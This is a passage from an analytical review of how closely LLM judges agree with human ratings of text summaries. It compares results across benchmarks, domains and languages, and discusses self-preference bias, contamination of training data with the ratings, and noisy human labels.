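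Liu and colleagues looked into this when they introduced G-Eval, using data from Zhang and colleagues. Zhang's team had paid freelance writers to summarise news articles in about 50 words and had a version of GPT-3.5 do the same. Six people then compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing which was which. Liu's team grouped the pairs by whether people had preferred the human-written summary, preferred the model's or rated them equal, and had GPT-4 score both summaries in each pair.

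GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than the human-written ones in all three groups, including the one where people had preferred the human-written summary. Its scores still partly matched human preferences, since it rated the human-written summaries higher when people had preferred them than when they hadn't.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same criteria GPT-3.5 uses to write them, or good summaries may be hard to judge. The human judgments at least partly support the second explanation, because Krippendorff's alpha for overall preference was only 0.07, barely above chance. With labels that noisy, the pairs where people preferred the human-written summary differ little from the rest. If GPT-4 generally favors GPT-3.5's summaries, that preference would appear in every group, so finding it in this one adds little.

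GPT-4's general leaning still needs explaining, since the six people as a group liked both kinds of summary equally. It could be a bias, or it may be a taste that some people share. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals had steady preferences of their own. One of them, who had also written summaries for the study, chose the model's summaries 57% of the time, although the model copied far more from the article than that person did.

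A fixed bonus for model-written text doesn't change the order of the summaries if they all come from language models. Bias can distort the ranking when the comparison includes human-written summaries, or when the judge favours one model's text over another's.

### Two studies from 2026 with opposite results

*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used nine models to compare human and model summaries from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. The nine were fairly small, with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters, and most were open. The researchers kept only articles with a human summary of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for about 100 words, so that length would not decide the choice. They showed each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it stayed the same.

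The LLM judges rarely chose the human-written summary. They favoured the model's summary most when it shared little wording with the human one, even if the model had only a billion parameters. When the two were similar, the judges mostly chose based on the order in which the summaries appeared.

Fang and colleagues call this a bias, but they collected no human preferences, so the judges may have been right. This is quite likely for CNN/DailyMail, where Zhang and colleagues' raters gave the human-written reference summaries an average of 3.20 for coherence and 3.94 for relevance, compared with 4.15 and 4.60 for the best OpenAI model in that study. A judge that agreed perfectly with those raters would usually reject the human summary too.

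In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), human raters preferred the human summaries to those written by models. For each document, people and five LLMs (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) rated and ranked one human summary and one summary from each of the same five LLMs. The study used five datasets that are more demanding than SummEval, including EU legal texts in 24 languages and CNNSum, which despite its name consists of long Chinese texts.

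Strong LLM judges don't automatically prefer model-written text. They ranked the human-written summary above a given model's in 70% to 95% of cases, excluding each judge's ranking of its own summary, and people did so in 66% to 90%. Both groups preferred the human summaries for content and accuracy, but the models' summaries matched or beat them on coherence in at least some cases.

Agreement was also high for individual documents. Tau was between 0.61 and 0.78, depending on the judge and the aspect, compared with G-Eval's 0.418 on SummEval. Part of the difference comes from better human ratings, since the crowd workers had to pass a test against experts and their alpha was at least 0.70 on every aspect. The range in quality probably also contributed, because each set of six contained one summary that usually won.

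A rough calculation shows how much the human summary could have raised agreement. Judges and people agreed on 77% of all pairs of summaries, averaged over judges and aspects. (A tau of 0.61 to 0.78 would imply more, so ties may have counted against the judges.) Six summaries make 15 pairs, five of which include the human summary. If judges and people agreed on all five, they must have agreed on about 66% of the pairs between two models. If the human summary was no easier to place than the others, they agreed on about 77% of those pairs. G-Eval's tau on SummEval corresponds to about 71%, which is between these two estimates, so the newest judges seem to rank the newest models' summaries about as well as GPT-4 ranked those of 2017 to 2019.

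The judges favoured their own summaries. When the researchers added each judge's scores for its own summaries back into the five-judge average, the human summaries' lead over that model shrank for every model and aspect, by 0.09 points on average. Since each judge contributes a fifth of the average, this means judges scored their own summaries about 0.45 points higher, on average, than the other four judges did. For Claude's faithfulness scores, the same calculation gives a gap of more than one point on a five-point scale. When one of several models of similar quality is the judge, this bias is likely to affect their ranking.

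### What to expect of SummEval's figure now

Zhang and colleagues' ratings give some idea of how much the range of quality has narrowed. They tested 18 combinations of model and method on CNN/DailyMail. Three were GPT-3 models that weren't trained to follow instructions and saw no example summaries in the prompt, and they often failed to produce a proper summary. The average relevance scores of the other 15 have a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 0.36 for the 12 abstractive systems in SummEval.

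That is close to the example at the start, where halving the range lowered r from 0.5 to 0.28. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues used crowd workers, who may spread their scores less than experts do. Single summaries also vary more than a system's average, so the range of quality among summaries of one article has probably narrowed by less than half. For a judge as good as GPT-4 was in 2023, a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 seems a fair guess on present-day summaries. The results of Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that stronger judges have regained much of the lost correlation, as long as they aren't grading their own summaries.

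## Whether the agreement carries over to other data

SummEval contains one set of ratings for one collection of news articles. Dai and colleagues point out that most other benchmarks for testing summary metrics also use news. An LLM judge could agree with SummEval's experts but disagree with human raters on other data, either because it handles news better than other texts or because it saw the experts' ratings in training. Published correlations on other data range from about zero to well above those on SummEval.

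### Three other sets of news summaries

Wang and colleagues also tried their ChatGPT prompts on NewsRoom, where people rated summaries from seven systems for coherence, relevance, informativeness and fluency. The table gives the average summary-level rho on both benchmarks:

| Judge or metric | SummEval | NewsRoom |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 100-point scale | 0.425 | 0.504 |
| ChatGPT, stars | 0.417 | 0.460 |
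| ChatGPT, stars, with reference | 0.411 | 0.443 |
| ChatGPT, 100-point scale, with reference | 0.402 | 0.439 |
| BARTScore, no extra training | 0.286 | 0.650 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.192 | 0.119 |

ChatGPT agreed with people more closely on NewsRoom than on SummEval with every prompt. On NewsRoom it also did far better than ROUGE, but BARTScore did much better than ChatGPT, even in its basic version, which had been well behind ChatGPT on SummEval. The basic version's rho more than doubled from SummEval to NewsRoom although the metric hadn't changed, so ChatGPT's smaller rise is probably due to the data too.

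On REALSumm, which also takes its articles from CNN/DailyMail, ChatGPT did worse than the older metrics. ROUGE-1 had a summary-level rho of 0.498, while ChatGPT with the star prompt and a reference summary had 0.195.

Wang and colleagues blame the way REALSumm's human scores were collected. Its raters used the pyramid method, which breaks the reference summary into small units of content and counts how many of them a system's summary mentions. If the reference contains five facts, summary A, which repeats four of them, scores 80%. Summary B, which has two of them and three other important facts from the article, scores 40%. Someone who had read only the article might well prefer B. ROUGE would usually score A higher, because a summary that repeats the reference's facts tends to repeat its words as well.

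This explanation is convincing but incomplete. Showing ChatGPT the reference raised the pooled rho on REALSumm from 0.185 to 0.276 on the 100-point scale and from 0.170 to 0.224 with stars, but barely changed the pooled figures on SummEval. Even 0.276 is only about half of ROUGE-1's pooled 0.533 on REALSumm. ChatGPT was still asked to grade each summary, while the raters counted how many of the reference's facts it contained, so their tasks differed.

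The third set, QAGS, covers only factual consistency. One part uses CNN/DailyMail and the other uses XSum's BBC articles. Liu and colleagues report these values of rho:

| Judge or metric | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | QAGS, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.516 | 0.406 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 |
| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.418 | 0.083 |

Both of GPT-4's figures are higher than its 0.507 for consistency on SummEval. But UniEval and BARTScore improved even more on the CNN/DailyMail part, so that part seems to be easier for every method. By Pearson's r, GPT-4 scores lower there (0.631) than both UniEval (0.682) and BARTScore (0.735).

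The XSum part is more informative because its summaries reword the article more, whereas the CNN/DailyMail summaries mostly copy it. BARTScore's likelihood measure works when accurate statements are copied from the article and invented ones are not. Its rho falls from 0.680 on CNN/DailyMail to 0.159 on XSum, where accurate statements also use new wording. GPT-4's rho falls by only 0.148, which suggests that its scores depend to some extent on meaning and not just wording.

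### Whether the judges have seen the ratings

A model whose training data included a benchmark may do well on it without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions of the benchmark's examples as contamination, along with exact copies.

Contamination is a problem for an LLM judge mainly if the training data included the ratings. Having seen a CNN/DailyMail article before probably helps little, but a model that had memorised the experts' scores could repeat them without judging the summaries. The makers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes SummEval's public ratings. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) states that it cannot rule out contamination for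 this reason and can only look for indirect signs of it. Jev is the judge with the highest aspect-by-aspect average on SummEval.

Two tests in *FreeEval* (2024), a toolkit for evaluating language models, check for memorised text more directly. Min-K prob looks only at the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, since a memorised text should contain few words that the model rates as very unlikely. The other test uses the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the whole text. Both need the model's word probabilities, which providers do not always release.

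Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models have memorized SummEval's ratings. A simple one would show a model part of the ratings file and check whether it produces the next scores correctly more often than it could by reading the summaries and guessing. For now, the best evidence comes from a set of summaries whose human scores have never been online.

### Eval4NLP

Leiter, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *The Eval4NLP 2023 Shared Task on Prompting Large Language Models*, describe a competition in which teams built judges from a fixed list of open models and could not train them further. For the final test, the organisers took sections of Wikipedia articles that had appeared after 15 July 2023 and had five systems summarise them. Annotators then worked through each summary:

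1. They rated how relevant each sentence of the article was.
2. They matched the facts in the summary to those sentences.
3. They marked anything in the summary that the article did not contain.
4. They marked errors of language and structure.

A formula combined all this into one score per summary. The final set has 671 summaries. It uses scores from only one of the two annotators, the one who was faster and more consistent.

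Larionov and colleagues ran their 12 models or settings on these summaries as well as on SummEval. Kendall's tau was much higher on Eval4NLP for every one of them. These are some of the results:

| Judge | SummEval, average of four aspects | Eval4NLP, one overall score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, three settings | 0.333–0.337 | 0.644–0.645 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.346 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.399 | 0.630 |
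| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.393 | 0.619 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.351 | 0.583 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 0.355 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.228 | 0.488 |

If the agreement on SummEval came mainly from memorised ratings, it should have dropped on Eval4NLP, where the models had no ratings to memorise. Instead it rose by between 0.19 and 0.31. Larionov and colleagues describe the test as free of contamination, which goes slightly too far, because models released in 2025 may well have read the Wikipedia articles. But they can't have read the scores. (The reasoning versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama trailed their ordinary counterparts here too, so that pattern is not peculiar to SummEval.)

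Part of the rise comes from comparing an overall score with an average over separate aspects, since overall scores are easier to predict. So the rise doesn't mean that the judges are better at grading summaries of Wikipedia than of news. In the competition, Leiter and colleagues let the teams practise on SummEval, with its four ratings averaged into one overall score. The two best teams had a tau of about 0.45 on SummEval, and of 0.633 and 0.615 on the Wikipedia summaries. A gap of 0.17 or 0.18 still remains when both sides use overall scores.

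The summaries probably explain much of the rest. One of the five systems had learned to summarise patents, and its summary of the life of a trader named Wimble calls him the subject of a patent application, then repeats over and over that Wimble is the son of Wimble. Any judge can rank that summary last, and a few like it widen the range of quality enough to raise the correlation.

The Eval4NLP summaries seem easy to rank, since even BERTScore, a much simpler metric, had a tau of 0.578 when it compared each summary with the article, and only two teams beat it. Liu and colleagues list a tau of 0.175 for BERTScore on SummEval, where it compares summaries with a reference. o3-mini's lead over BERTScore therefore shrinks from about 0.16 on SummEval to about 0.07 on Eval4NLP. This could be a sign of memorisation, although there was hardly any room for a larger lead on Eval4NLP, because the two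 annotators' scores had a tau of only 0.625 with each other on the 373 summaries they both rated.

Memorised ratings are therefore unlikely to be the main source of the agreement on SummEval, although this comparison is too loose to detect an effect of a few hundredths. The 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also supports this conclusion, because its judges agreed closely with newly collected human ratings.

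### From science fiction to council meetings

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, compared news with eight other kinds of text. For each kind, they chose 25 texts that had led at least one of nine summarisation systems to make something up, according to an automatic check. They used the summaries from all nine systems, 2,025 in total. Crowd workers looked for factual errors in every sentence and matched the sentences to a list of the text's key facts. Each summary then had three scores, all percentages:

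- Faithfulness is the share of its sentences that contain no factual error.
- Completeness is the share of the key facts that it covers.
- Conciseness is the share of its sentences that match a key fact.

The judge was GPT-4-turbo, with G-Eval's prompts adapted to these three qualities. The coefficients are Pearson's r between the judge's and the people's scores for single summaries, not for systems' averages:

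| Kind of text | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Lifestyle advice | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Government reports | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Medical papers | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Science fiction | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Everyday conversations | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Booking conversations | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Interviews | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
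| Meetings | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.45 |

News isn't clearly the easiest material for LLMs to judge. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people on faithfulness was higher for news than for other material, but its agreement on completeness was about average, and on conciseness it hardly agreed with them at all. SummEval's relevance rating covers both completeness and conciseness, so a judge could correlate decently with people on relevance even if it detects missing facts but not superfluous ones.

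The completeness scores are also relevant to REALSumm because they are based on counting facts from a list, much like the pyramid method. With a prompt written for that task, the judge's scores correlated with human ratings at r = 0.57 on news. This supports the view that ChatGPT did badly on REALSumm largely because its prompt didn't ask it to count facts.

However, a prompt that works well on news can fail on other kinds of text. The adapted prompts had the judge check faithfulness sentence by sentence. Lee and colleagues also tried a prompt that asks for one faithfulness score for the whole summary. It did slightly better than the sentence-by-sentence version on news, with an r of 0.65, and much better on lifestyle advice, with 0.72. On medical papers, its scores had no useful relation to human judgement, with an r of −0.14, compared with 0.55 for the sentence-by-sentence version.

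Older trained metrics have the same problem to a greater degree. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ramprasad and others of metrics that check facts by answering questions or by testing whether the article implies the summary. These metrics had a rho between 0.45 and 0.59 on news, but between −0.03 and 0.11 on biomedical texts. In UniSumEval, most metrics of this type had correlations near zero on most kinds of text, including news, so GPT-4-turbo was a clear improvement on them.

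The faithfulness figures are probably too high. To make long texts manageable, Lee and colleagues showed the crowd workers a language model's verdict on each sentence, with its reasons. This raised agreement among the workers (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.28 to 0.63. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that two experts later rechecked a sample of the labels, and that 95% of those they found wrong matched the model's suggestion. When people copy a model's mistakes, another model that makes the same mistakes appears to agree with people. The completeness and conciseness scores are not wholly independent of the judge either, because GPT-4-turbo drafted the key facts, which other models and then people checked.

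### Hotel advertisements and the case for counting words

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about LLM judges, finding them unreliable. They studied hotel highlights, which are short lines a language model writes about a hotel's attractions from its description and reviews. They also found that simple word counts agree surprisingly well with people about factual errors, but the two findings come from separate experiments.

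In the first, between 19 and 22 people checked each of 120 highlights for errors, and the human score was the share who found one. The number of words that a highlight shares with the hotel's description correlated with that score at a rho of 0.63. A recent model that tests whether the description implies the highlight reached 0.67, and an older one of the same type only 0.08. Word counts suit this task because an invented attraction usually adds words that aren't in the description. One deliberately false highlight describes views of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai.

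The LLM judges appeared only in the second experiment, where they and crowd workers marked the exact words that were wrong in 496 other examples. GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. Schmidtová and colleagues measured the match with F1, which combines the share of a judge's marks that people also made with the share of people's marks that the judge found. These are the results when any overlap between two marks counts as a match:

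| Comparison | Longer descriptions | Shorter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One group of people with the other | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o with each group of people | 0.19 and 0.26 | 0.27 and 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 with each group of people | 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.20 and 0.23 |

The paper states that no model reached the human level, but GPT-4o nearly did on the shorter descriptions. The human level was also very low. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and in a sample of 60 errors they marked, 32 were not errors. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed the attention check that most workers failed.

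The study gives good reason to distrust an LLM judge's count of errors, but it doesn't compare the judges with word counts on the same ratings. An F1 of 0.27 and a rho of 0.63 measure different things, so the lower number doesn't mean a worse result.

Word-overlap metrics also do poorly on some data. In *References Matter*, three master's students rated summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, including summaries by four LLMs. Metrics that compare a summary with a reference had little or no correlation with these ratings. The LLMs' average relevance scores were all between 4.07 and 4.26 out of 5, so the LLMs would have been hard for any metric to rank.

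### English and Chinese

Min and colleagues tested four judges in two languages. They took 25 English documents from each of six domains, including news, medical papers and meetings, and had GPT-4o translate them into Chinese. A second model flagged doubtful sentences, which bilingual reviewers corrected. Eight systems summarised the English documents and seven the Chinese ones, giving 2,250 summaries. As before, the scores are percentages for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and the coefficients are Pearson's r for single summaries. This time, the crowd workers saw arguments for and against each sentence instead of a single verdict. Their labels matched those of the two experts with an accuracy of 93%, compared with 80% for UniSumEval.

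| Judge | Faithfulness, English / Chinese | Completeness, English / Chinese | Conciseness, English / Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.62 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.57 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.76 | 0.55 / 0.55 |

All four judges agreed less with human raters on faithfulness in Chinese than in English, with an average drop of about 0.09. On the other two qualities, the average drop was small and varied by model. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed more with raters on completeness in Chinese than in English, while Llama agreed less on all three qualities. For all four judges, agreement also varied more across domains in Chinese.

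Measured by Pearson's r, agreement on the English data is about the same as on SummEval. The four judges' English averages here lie between 0.61 and 0.65, and Hu and colleagues found an average of 0.632 for GPT-4 on SummEval. Most of the English coefficients are well above G-Eval's 0.514, but that figure is Spearman's rho, so they can't be compared with it directly.

One weak system may also have raised the judges' correlation with human raters. The English summaries by mT5, an older model, averaged 12% for faithfulness, compared with 84% to 89% for the six LLMs, and 4% for completeness, compared with 37% to 55%. About one summary in eight was therefore easy to place at the bottom, and the correlation with human raters on the LLMs' summaries alone must be lower.

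The results for Chinese come from translated documents, which may be easier for a model trained largely on English than texts by Chinese writers. They also combine news with five other domains. Min and colleagues mention two multilingual, news-only collections, mFACE and MFHHD, which would allow a more direct test of whether LLM judges agree with readers of news in other languages.
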